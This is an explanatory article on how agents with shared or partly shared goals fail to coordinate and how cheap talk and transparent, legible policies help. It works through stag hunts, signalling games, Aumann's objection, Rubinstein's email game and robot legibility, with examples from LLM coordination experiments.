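# How communication and transparent policies help agents coordinate

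## Why agents with compatible goals fail to coordinate

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another's, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road or colleagues arrive at a meeting at the same time. Coordination can fail even when everyone wants it to succeed, because each agent's best action depends on what the others will do, and no one can see that in advance. Philosophers have written about this problem since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and computer scientists now face it in software agents. Two common remedies are for agents to tell one another what they are about to do and to act by rules that others can predict or read.

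In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of large language models play a guessing game. The first player, Alice, sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and the second, Bob, guesses from behind a wall. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair ends up with 5. Either player can quit instead, which earns the pair 1 point if Alice quits and half a point if Bob does. In one episode, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. In its written reasoning, Gemini acknowledged that nothing favoured one meaning of the light over the other, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 treated "on" for dog as the natural reading and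 guessed wrong. The pair lost 10 points, even though the models shared every point and were instructed to play in a way that would work with an independently made partner.

The models failed because their rules didn't fit together, though neither rule was bad in itself. Gemini 3 Pro uses the same code consistently, and it does well when a copy of itself plays Bob. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it has observed. Formally, it gives the probability of each available action after any history of observations and actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Its outcome is stable in this sense. A *coordination game* has several stable outcomes, and each player's best action depends on matching or fitting the others' actions. The guessing game has at least three: both players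 use "on" for cat, both use "on" for dog, or Alice takes down the wall.

The two light codes are *conventions*, equally good ways to coordinate that work only because everyone involved expects them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts hold that conventions are "up to us", meaning that nothing in nature determines them.

A *coordination failure* can take two forms. The players may mismatch and reach no stable outcome, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did, or they may settle on a stable outcome that is worse for every player than another they could have reached. By that definition, even a careful pair that takes down the wall has failed, because a shared code would have earned 10 points instead of 5. But a pair without a shared code is right to take down the wall. If Alice signals and Bob guesses, the pair can expect 10p − 10(1 − p) points, where p is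 the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice means it. This is more than 5 only when p is above 0.75, and two strangers choosing between equally good codes have no reason to think p is much above 0.5.

### Miscoordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes two kinds of failure to cooperate: miscoordination, between agents with the same goal, and conflict, between agents with different goals. In the strict sense, agents have the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically. Teammates who care only about winning a shared prize meet this test, but two runners who both want the gold medal don't, because only one can win. Human teammates seldom meet it completely, since each may also want to score the winning point, but an operator can give two software agents exactly the same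 objective. The report also allows for miscoordination between agents whose interests merely overlap a great deal. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road each stand to lose far more from a collision than they could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

Coordination failures and conflicts need different remedies. When agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its action and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. Such an announcement doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of conflict. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate still gains by defecting. Remedies for conflict therefore have to change the incentives or bind the parties. Those discussed by Hammond and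 colleagues include payments between agents, credible commitments, principles for dividing gains, and outside regulation.

They also expect that miscoordination will fade as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but that greater capability may make conflict worse. The first prediction now looks less secure, because Hayler and colleagues found that stronger models, and models given more time to reason, did not reliably coordinate better.

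### The stag hunt

The coordination game that comes up most often is the stag hunt, which derives from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Men hunting a deer succeed only if each keeps to his post, but a man who sees a hare run past will leave to chase it. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) uses the game as a model of the social contract. He finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where a man who rows alone tires himself and gets nowhere.

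Suppose each hunter chooses stag or hare without seeing the others' choices. If all choose stag, each gets 10, but if anyone chooses hare, those who chose stag get 0. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the others do. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines a family of games in which the risky choice yields more as more players make it. This game is an extreme case because choosing stag yields nothing unless every hunter does it.

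Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria. A hunter who switches to hare while the others hunt stag gets 3 instead of 10, and one who switches to stag while the others hunt hare gets 0 instead of 3. Everyone prefers the all-stag outcome, so only doubt about the others can keep a hunter from choosing stag. The payoffs determine how likely the others must be to choose stag for it to be the better choice. With two hunters, let q be the probability that the other chooses stag. The expected payoff is 10q from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better when q is above 0.3. With four hunters, all three of the others must choose stag. If each does so independently with probability q, the expected payoff from stag is 10q³, so q must exceed the cube root of 0.3, or about 0.67. For n hunters, the threshold is 0.3 to the power 1/(n − 1).

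| Number of hunters | Probability of stag required from each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 |

The prizes are the same in every row, but the better choice depends on the size of the party. A hunter who thinks each companion is equally likely to choose stag or hare should hunt stag in a pair, where it yields 5 on average, and hare in a party of four, where stag yields 1.25. Hume also thought that larger groups find it harder to coordinate. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, he says two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand people hardly could.

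These thresholds assume that the others decide independently. If all three companions have heard the same announcement or grew up with the same custom, their choices may be correlated. If the correlation is perfect, so that either all three come or none does, a 0.3 chance of each coming is enough again. Anything that correlates the others' choices can therefore help a large group, even if it makes no single member more reliable.

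The size of the prize also matters. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 3 for hare and 0 for hunting stag alone, so in a pair, stag is the better choice only if the other player is more than 75% likely to hunt it. Hare is therefore better at even odds, which makes it the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, while all-stag is the *payoff-dominant* one. In the two-player game with a prize of 10, stag is both, so conclusions about one version do not automatically carry over to the other. For instance, Skyrms reports that a population which drifts towards whatever has been doing best, with a few random switches, will spend almost all its time hunting hare. That result depends on hare being the better choice at even odds.

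The single number q leaves out a further difficulty, which is that each hunter's choice depends on what he believes about the other, whose choice depends in turn on what he believes about the first. Two people may both be eager to hunt stag and still go after hares, because neither is sure that the other is sure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Hume held that people can act together only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. Later writers required the stronger condition of *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

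Some conflicts become stag hunts once the parties expect to meet again. Skyrms uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Suppose each player chooses between always defecting and conditional cooperation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two conditional cooperators each expect a total of 3/(1 − 0.6), or 7.5. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 4 once and 2 in any later rounds, for an expected total of 7, so would do better by cooperating conditionally. But two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a conditional cooperator who meets one expects only 4, so mutual defection is stable too. Conditional cooperation is the better choice only for a player who thinks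 the other will choose it with a probability above two-thirds.

### Matching games

Stag hunters agree about which outcome is best, but players in a matching game have equally good options and only need to choose the same one. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Being willing to take risks doesn't help, and often there is no safe option to fall back on. A driver only needs to know which side the others are more likely to choose, and has no reason to prefer either side if both are equally likely.

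Training can create a mismatch in conventions where none existed. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment is too small, and the model too out of date, to estimate how often today's systems would fail, but the result can be attributed to the added training because that was the difference between the two conditions.

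Sometimes the players have to choose different actions, as when two cars meet and one must go first. The Miami New Times article *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* described a video of two driverless Waymo taxis that sat motionless at a junction while traffic built up, until one of them turned right. The newspaper had no explanation from Waymo, so the cause is unknown. In principle, though, two cars that follow the same rule can get stuck because a rule that makes one wait also makes the other wait.

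### Messages and transparent policies

Skyrms points out that for hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change her beliefs about what the others will do, and that rational choice theory does little to explain how or why this would happen. Messages and transparent policies are two ways to change those beliefs.

A message usually changes what the hearer believes about the sender's next action. In a pair, "I will hunt stag tomorrow" is enough if it raises the hearer's estimate that the speaker will do so above 0.3, which requires some reason to believe the promise. A larger party needs more assurance. Suppose that four hunters each give every companion an even chance of hunting stag, and one of them makes a promise that the rest believe. Each listener still depends on two uncertain companions. The chance that both come is 0.25, so hunting stag yields 2.5 on average, less than a hare.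 A second believed promise raises that average to 5. This calculation leaves out any effect of the first promise on the other listeners, which could be large if all of them heard it together. Messages also need a shared meaning, which the light in the guessing game lacked even though Bob received it.

Knowing an agent's policy can change others' beliefs about all of its actions, including those in situations nobody thought to discuss. If Alice had known Bob's rule for reading the light, she would have known what to do for a cat and for a dog, in that round and every later one. Communication and transparent policies overlap as remedies, because an agent can announce its policy in a message. Saying "on means cat" before the game would have turned the pair's loss of 10 points into a gain of 10.

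The term *transparent policy* covers three different properties. Behaviour is *predictable* when an observer who knows the agent's goal would expect it. For example, anyone who knows that a colleague is leaving for the station can guess that she will take the shortest street. Behaviour is *legible* when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early. Someone crossing a square towards two neighbouring doors might bear left well before she needs to, so that an onlooker can tell by the halfway point which door she wants. A straighter path would be more predictable but less legible. A policy is *inspectable* when others can read its rule, code or stated principles before they act, as a customer can read a shop's returns policy before buying.

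Researchers do not use "legible", "predictable", "explicable" and "transparent" uniformly. The contrast between legible and predictable comes from robotics. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) describes a robot as legible when an observer can anticipate its goal, and predictable when an observer can predict its trajectory. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) narrows "predictable" to mean that an observer can predict how a half-finished action will end, and uses "explicable" for behaviour that meets expectations for a known task. The survey *Explicability?* (2018) uses "transparency" as another name for legibility.

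Transparency lets others respond well to an agent's policy, but this doesn't help when the policy is poor. In a stag hunt, a hunter who knows that her partner always takes the hare will take the hare too, because she can't catch a stag alone. A transparent agent may also be easier to exploit in a conflict.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what follows from stated payoffs and beliefs. That is enough to derive the 0.67 threshold, but not to determine how confident four actual hunters would be. Laboratory experiments with people can measure that confidence. The experimenter sets the payoffs and lets only some groups talk, so a difference in results is evidence about the effect of talking, though usually among strangers playing for small sums.

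Simulations with trained agents let researchers test thousands of pairings and inspect every policy. But the agents learn habits specific to their training partners, so researchers distinguish *self-play*, which tests an agent with its training partner or a copy of itself, from *cross-play*, which tests it with an independently made partner. Experiments that pair people with machines, mostly in short games, test whether a design that succeeds among machines also works with a human partner.

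Tests of language-model agents are easy to run and vary, but their results can change with the wording of a prompt and quickly become outdated as new models appear. Hayler and colleagues call success in their small games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. Deployed systems have the real stakes that all these tests lack, but they seldom have a comparison group. The Miami video shows a standoff between two cars, but it cannot show whether a different rule or a signal between them would have prevented it.

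## The theory of messages that cost nothing

A message is *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and the receiver cannot check it on arrival. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag tomorrow" and then hunts hares faces no penalty for having said it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) dispute some economists' conclusion that a rational listener should ignore such promises. They argue that talk affects payoffs only indirectly, through listeners' responses. A speaker who misleads a listener makes the listener choose badly, and if their interests are close enough, the speaker suffers too.

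In their example, a company called Rayco has two jobs and wants to give Sally the one that suits her. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to Rayco. The wrong job is worth nothing to either. Sally knows her ability, while Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. Without more information, Rayco should offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. If Sally states her ability and Rayco believes her, Rayco's average rises to 2 and Sally's rises from 0.5 to 1.5. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would get her a job worth nothing to her.

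### Why ignoring every message is always an equilibrium

The same game also has an equilibrium in which Sally's words change nothing. Suppose Rayco ignores whatever she says. Sally then gains nothing by choosing her words carefully, so she might as well *babble*, making remarks unrelated to her ability. Rayco is right to ignore such remarks, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. This *babbling equilibrium* exists however closely the players' interests agree, because the argument doesn't depend on their payoffs.

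There are also many equilibria in which Sally does inform Rayco, each with a different code. She could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or even "low" for high and "high" for low, as long as Rayco reads the code correctly. Farrell and Rabin call the differences between these codes "inessential", since Sally ends up in the right job under all of them. This is true for players who already share a code, but the differences can determine the outcome for strangers, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in the guessing game.

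Game theorists usually narrow down equilibria by discarding those that rest on implausible responses to unexpected moves. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that this fails for cheap talk because the usual tests compare moves by their payoffs, and all cheap-talk messages have the same direct payoff. Something from outside the game has to give the words their meaning, and Farrell and Rabin appeal to ordinary language. People who share English start from what a sentence usually means and then consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie. On this *rich-language assumption*, a listener may disbelieve a message but always understands it, and babbling is absurd in Sally's case.

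Farrell and Rabin also argue that people who share a language do not always convey as much as their incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco could hire her for one particular task, or as a manager who will choose the task herself. Hiring her as a manager is worth 3 to each of them. If Rayco knew the right task, it would hire her for that task alone, which is worth 5 to Rayco and only 2 to Sally. Sally reveals the task in one equilibrium, but only if Rayco interprets every possible remark, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the two tasks. If Rayco instead understands that she is refusing to tell, she keeps the information to herself and gets the manager's job.

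### When interests diverge

If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it is better paid, she will claim high ability in either case and Rayco learns nothing. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cases where the two sides' interests partly align. In their model, a sender knows a number t and wants the receiver to act as if it were t + b, where b measures how far their interests diverge. In equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains t. As b grows, the greatest possible number of intervals falls. For example, let t be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let each player's loss be the squared distance between the receiver's action and that player's ideal. When b is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the receiver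 responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 would like the action to be 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she is indifferent. Senders below 0.3 prefer the lower action and senders above it prefer the higher one. Many of those below would like to exaggerate a little, but the higher message would move the action too far. Once b reaches 0.25, the only equilibrium is babbling, where messages convey no information. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues show in *Straight Talk* (2017) that a longer conversation can achieve somewhat better payoffs than a single message when b lies between 0.125 and about 0.35.

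### Announcing an action

Agents who want to coordinate usually talk about what they plan to do. Unlike Sally's ability, a plan can still change after it is announced. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to have dinner together. The town has three equally good restaurants, where a shared meal is worth 3 to each of them, and a poor one at the railway station, where it is worth 1. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2."

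Roberto can apply two tests to this remark. A message is *self-committing* if the sender wants to do what she announced when the receiver believes her. Susan's remark passes, because if she thinks Roberto will go to Eatery 2, she wants to go there too. In general, an announced action passes this test when it and the receiver's best response to it form a Nash equilibrium. A message is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when she intends to do what she announced. Susan's remark also passes this test, because if she were going to Eatery 3, she would not want Roberto waiting at Eatery 2. Farrell and Rabin show that if it is common knowledge that players believe messages that pass both tests, Susan and Roberto are certain to get 3 each.

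A convention may serve people less well than a message would. If everyone in town knows the station as the place to meet, two people who can't talk may both go there and get a payoff of 1 each. Farrell and Rabin argue that conventions are seldom the best available choice because they developed for other occasions, whereas a message can fit the current situation.

All this assumes that one person speaks and the other listens. If Susan says "Eatery 2" while Roberto says "Eatery 3", each remark passes both tests, but they still haven't agreed on a restaurant. If they are indifferent between the two, they can try again until they agree. Agreeing is harder when each has a different favourite.

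### What talk achieves when each side has a favourite

Farrell's *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987) analyses firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Their payoffs have the form of the battle of the sexes, a game in which Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the boxing and Chris the opera. If they meet, the one who prefers that event gets 3 and the other gets 1. If they don't, both get 0. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* uses the same payoffs to illustrate Farrell's argument.

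Both meeting at the boxing and both meeting at the opera are equilibria, but nothing tells Pat and Chris which one to expect. Farrell therefore assumes that they behave symmetrically, each going to their own favourite with the same probability p. If Pat goes to the boxing, Chris is there with probability 1 − p, so Pat expects 3(1 − p). If Pat goes to the opera, Chris is there with probability p, so Pat expects p. Pat will randomise only if the two are equal:

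3(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.75.

The two agents meet when exactly one of them gives way, which happens with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. Each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Either could raise that to 1 by always giving way, if the other could count on it.

Now let them make simultaneous announcements first. Farrell assumes that if the announcements fit together, both players carry them out, and that if they clash, both players ignore them and randomise as before, which is worth 0.75 to each. Let a be the probability that each announces their own favourite. By announcing the boxing, Pat gets 3 if Chris also says boxing, with probability 1 − a, and otherwise 0.75. By announcing the opera, Pat gets 1 if Chris says opera, with probability a, and otherwise 0.75. Setting the two equal gives

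3(1 − a) + 0.75a = a + 0.75(1 − a), so a = 0.9.

The announcements agree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases the players still meet 37.5% of the time, which adds 30.75 percentage points and brings the total to 48.75%. As a check, the average payoff from a meeting is 2 per player, so each player's expected payoff is 2 × 0.4875, or 0.975. This equals the expected payoff from announcing one's favourite, 3 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9.

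The same steps work for any number of rounds. Let v be the payoff each player expects if the added round fails. Adding that round then raises the expected payoff to (3 − v²)/(4 − 2v).

| Rounds of talk | Chance of insisting on one's favourite at the first opportunity | Chance of meeting | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 37.50% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 90% | 48.75% | 0.975 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 49.98% | 0.9997 |

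More rounds bring the chance of meeting ever closer to 50%, but never above it. A player who gives in at once gets 1 if the other insists. If the other gives in too, the announcements clash and the player gets v, which is less than 1. Giving in is therefore worth less than 1 on average, and so is insisting, because the players are indifferent between the two. With an average payoff below 1, they meet less than half the time. Extra rounds help so little because they also make each player more likely to insist, as the second column shows. According to Farrell and Rabin, Matthew Rabin proved in 1994 that, with enough rounds, each player in any game can expect at least the payoff they would get in the other player's favourite equilibrium. Here that minimum is 1, the value that Farrell's players approach from below.

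The result therefore depends on what the player who gives way receives. Rasmusen (2001) points out in *Notes on Item 30* that in Farrell's market, a firm that stays out gains when its rival enters. He calls this a special assumption, since one would ordinarily expect a firm outside a market to earn nothing there. If the firm that gave way earned nothing, then by the argument above, no amount of symmetrical talk could raise either firm's expected payoff above 0.

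The 50% ceiling depends on how Farrell's players talk. If only Pat may speak, Pat says "boxing", Chris follows, and they always meet. Farrell and Rabin also describe a simultaneous procedure that is fair and always works. Each player says "odd" or "even" at random, and they go to the boxing if the words match and to the opera if they differ. Neither player can change the odds alone, so each has an expected payoff of 2. But the players must agree on the procedure beforehand, and Farrell and Rabin think people are more likely to argue for their favourites.

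It is also doubtful that the players would return to randomising after a clash, because both would prefer either meeting place. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, call an equilibrium communication-proof if players who have already talked could not use another round of talk to move together to an equilibrium that is better for them. Farrell's fallback fails this test because it gives each player a payoff of 0.75, while even the less favoured meeting place gives 1. Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, found that in a related setting, where firms have private information about themselves, cheap talk can lead to an efficient outcome in every contingency.

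The figure of 37.5% for play without talk is open to question too. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, considers a population in which some players assume that others choose at random, and so go to their own favourite place, while others anticipate this and go to the other player's favourite. If there are equal numbers of both, a random pair meets half the time without talking, which is as good as Farrell's players could do with unlimited talk. *Level-k* models of this kind don't assume equilibrium. They assume instead that each player reasons a limited number of steps about the other. *Let's talk it over* applies a level-k model to Farrell's and Rabin's analyses of talk and reaches very different conclusions about how effective talk is. But Farrell's central point doesn't depend on the exact percentages. Even a small conflict over where to meet gives each player a reason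 to hold out, and talking longer doesn't remove that reason.

### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise may not lead the players in a stag hunt to the best outcome, even though they agree on what it is. Farrell and Rabin retell his game with two hunters. The payoffs are as follows, with Artemis's first.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
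|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis says that she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she herself intends. Even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope competes with her for rabbits. Artemis will therefore promise to hunt stag in either case, so her promise should not change Calliope's estimate of the probability that Artemis will hunt stag. In Aumann's words, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". If Calliope's estimate was below 7/8, the level at which stag becomes the better choice in this game, she still hunts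 rabbits.

The objection depends on whether someone who plans to hunt hare gains by misleading her partner. In the stag hunts described earlier, she gains nothing, because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Aumann's rabbit hunter gains 1, and even that small gain makes the promise suspect. The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme, since a promise to cooperate there fails both tests.

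| Announcement | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm off to Eatery 2" | Yes | Yes |
| "I will hunt stag", in Aumann's game | Yes | No |
| "I will cooperate", in a single prisoner's dilemma | No | No |

Joseph Farrell replied in a 1988 paper that it matters whether the sender chooses her action before or after sending the message. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits when she speaks, Farrell found Aumann's criticism "compelling", because she has a plan to conceal. If she speaks before deciding, she has no plan yet. After promising to hunt stag, she must still choose what to do, and her best choice is to keep the promise if she is more than 7/8 sure that Calliope believed her. Farrell and Rabin make the same point more generally when they describe a self-committing message as part of a two-stage process. The message can convey the speaker's intention, and it can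 also change what she has reason to do by changing what she expects the listener to do.

The reply shows that a promise can work, but not that it must. If Artemis expects Calliope to dismiss the promise, her best choice is to hunt rabbits, and then Calliope is right to dismiss it. In his lecture, Crawford lists two sensible equilibria for the stag hunt with one speaker: she announces stag and hunts it, or she announces hare and hunts that. More rounds of talk don't remove the second equilibrium. Farrell had called the case in which the message comes first "rather unclear". Farrell and Rabin concede the force of Aumann's argument and say only that they "suspect" talk will do a lot to bring the hunters to the stag.

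Antitrust law gives their suspicion some support. Suppose that two rival firms compete month after month, and one offers to cut its output if the other does the same. Like Artemis's promise, the offer is self-committing, because a firm does best to keep its output low if raising it would end its rival's restraint. But the offer is not self-signalling, since even a firm that plans to cheat would profit from a month of restraint by its rival. Antitrust authorities object to such talk, which they would have no reason to do if it had no effect.

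Ellingsen and Östling explain why a promise might reassure the listener even in Aumann's game. They assume that players doubt each other's rationality and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain from lying. As a speaker, the simplest player in their model expects the other to choose at random, whatever is announced. This player expects 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from rabbits, so hunts rabbits and truthfully announces it. As a listener, the same player believes announcements and responds to "stag" by hunting stag. A speaker who reasons one step further expects to meet such a listener, so announces stag, hunts it and gets 9. Two steps of reasoning by each player are enough for both to hunt stag. This result depends on the assumption of truthfulness, which does not follow from the game's payoffs. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's conjecture and Farrell's point about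 timing with human players.

### Messages that may not arrive

The hunters so far have known that the message arrived. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) studied two players who must coordinate over a channel that occasionally loses messages, when only one of them knows which of two games they are playing. Their problem is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals can defeat an enemy only if they attack together, but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture.

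The logic is easiest to see in a simplified version with Skyrms's stag hunt payoffs, 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. Suppose there is a stag in the forest with probability 0.49, the probability of the state that calls for a message in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only Artemis can see whether the stag is there. If it isn't, anyone who hunts it gets 0. If it is, her computer automatically sends a message to Calliope's, which automatically confirms it. Artemis's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1% chance of failing. Each hunter sees how many messages her own computer has sent and then chooses what to hunt.

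- If Artemis's computer has sent nothing, there is no stag, and she hunts hare.
- If Calliope has received nothing, either there is no stag, which has probability 0.51, or there is one and the first message failed, which has probability 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049. The first explanation is about 99% likely, so she hunts hare.
- If Artemis's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either the message failed, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply failed, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first explanation is slightly more likely, at 50.25%. In that case Calliope has received nothing and hunts hare. Even if Calliope would hunt stag in the other case, stag yields Artemis at most 4 × 0.4975, or 1.99, so she hunts hare.
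- If Calliope's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, she faces the same odds. It is slightly more likely than not that her confirmation failed, which would leave Artemis in the position just described, hunting hare. So Calliope hunts hare as well.

The last step repeats for any number of messages from two up, so the hunters never hunt the stag. This holds even though, when there is a stag, about 99 messages arrive on average before one fails.

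Artemis and Calliope may both know that the stag is there without it being common knowledge. Once the first message arrives, Calliope knows about the stag. Once her confirmation arrives, Artemis knows that Calliope knows. After the next message arrives, Calliope knows that Artemis knows that she knows. Each delivery adds a layer, but whoever sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the next layer is always missing. Common knowledge requires every layer, so no finite chain of confirmations over an unreliable channel can produce it. Rubinstein's example shows that a very long chain can leave the players in the same position as a very short one.

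A system without confirmations works better. Suppose that Artemis's computer sends a single message and Calliope's never replies. Then there is an equilibrium in which Artemis hunts stag whenever she sees one and Calliope hunts stag whenever she receives the message. Artemis expects a payoff of 4 × 0.99, or 3.96, which is more than she would get from hunting hare, and Calliope can be certain that Artemis is hunting stag too. They catch the stag 99% of the times it is there. If Artemis instead expects a confirmation and doesn't get one, she is only 49.75% sure that Calliope received the message, compared with 99% when she expects no reply.

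The successful pair lack common knowledge too, since Artemis is never certain that her message arrived. They have a close approximation called *common p-belief*, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined in 1989. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone does so, and so on without end. After a single message arrives, the stag's presence is common 0.99-belief, which is enough in a game where each hunter needs to be more than 75% sure of the other. With endless confirmations, common belief never rises above 0.4975, however many messages get through. That level would still be enough in the stag hunt with a prize of 10, where each hunter needs to be only 30% sure. Artemis could then expect 4.975 from stag without receiving a reply, and the chain of reasoning that led both hunters to hare would break at its third step.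 Unreliable messages therefore do the most damage when agents already need a lot of confidence in each other to act together.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that players can also coordinate on the risky action if a mediator informs both of them symmetrically and messages fail rarely enough. If a mediator sent each hunter one message, and each message failed independently with probability ε, a hunter who received hers would expect 4(1 − ε) from stag, which is more than a hare as long as ε is below 25%. But *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can still be impossible when the original exchange is given more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

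## The theory of policies that others can predict or read

Suppose Bob, who reads the light in the guessing game, follows a fixed rule that Alice knows. She can match her code to his rule without working out what he expects of her, because his expectations don't affect the rule. When two agents share a goal and one agent's policy is fixed and known, the other only has to find the best response.

The problem returns if both agents adapt. Suppose Alice uses "on" for cat, Bob reads it as dog, and each finds out the other's rule. If both then switch to match the other, they mismatch again. Two people who keep stepping to the same side in a corridor have the same problem, even though each can see what the other is doing. Agents can break the cycle by choosing at random whether to switch. If each switches independently with probability one half, exactly one of them switches half the time, so they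 need two attempts on average to agree.

Alice's policy could instead be to use the light however Bob reads it, and Bob's could be to read it however Alice uses it. Each policy is sensible, and each player knows the other's completely, but together the policies don't determine what "on" means.

An agent can avoid this by fixing its policy and letting others see it. In the stag hunt with a prize of 10, if a hunter visibly hunts stag every day, her partner can get 10 by joining her or 3 by not joining. But when the players prefer different outcomes, each wants to commit first. If Chris sees that Pat will go to the boxing whatever happens, Chris does best to go too, which gives Pat 3 and Chris 1. Chris has the same reason to commit to the opera, and if both commit before seeing what the other has done, they get nothing.

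### Predictable and legible motion

An observer who can't read an agent's policy may still be able to infer it from what the agent does. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, define predictable and legible motion by two inferences that run in opposite directions. An observer who knows a robot's goal infers its path, and one who has seen part of its path infers its goal. In both cases the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. Each path has a cost, such as its length, and the observer thinks cheaper paths more likely:

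P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of path)

The most predictable path to a goal is therefore the cheapest one. For legibility, suppose the observer has watched the robot move from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is heading for a goal G is

P(G | S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)),

where C is the cost so far, V(Q, G) is the cost of the cheapest route from Q to G, and P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G at the start. The exponents add up to minus the length of the detour, meaning the extra distance the robot will have covered if G is its goal. Goals for which the movement so far would be a long detour lose probability. Dragan and colleagues score the legibility of a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, with more weight on the early moments.

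A small grid shows how this works. A robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for either a left-hand goal at (−2, 4) or a right-hand goal at (2, 4), which the observer considers equally likely. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and each step costs 1, so both goals are six steps away. If it first steps forward to (0, 1), either goal is five more steps away. The step is not a detour for either goal, and the observer stays at 50%. If it first steps right to (1, 0), the right-hand goal is five steps away but the left-hand goal is seven, which would make the journey to the left two steps longer than necessary. The probability of the right-hand goal is then

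1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

The table compares two routes to the right-hand goal. It gives the probability that the observer assigns to that goal after each step.

| Steps taken | Four forward, then two right | Two right, then four forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 88% | 98% |
| 6 | 98% | 98% |

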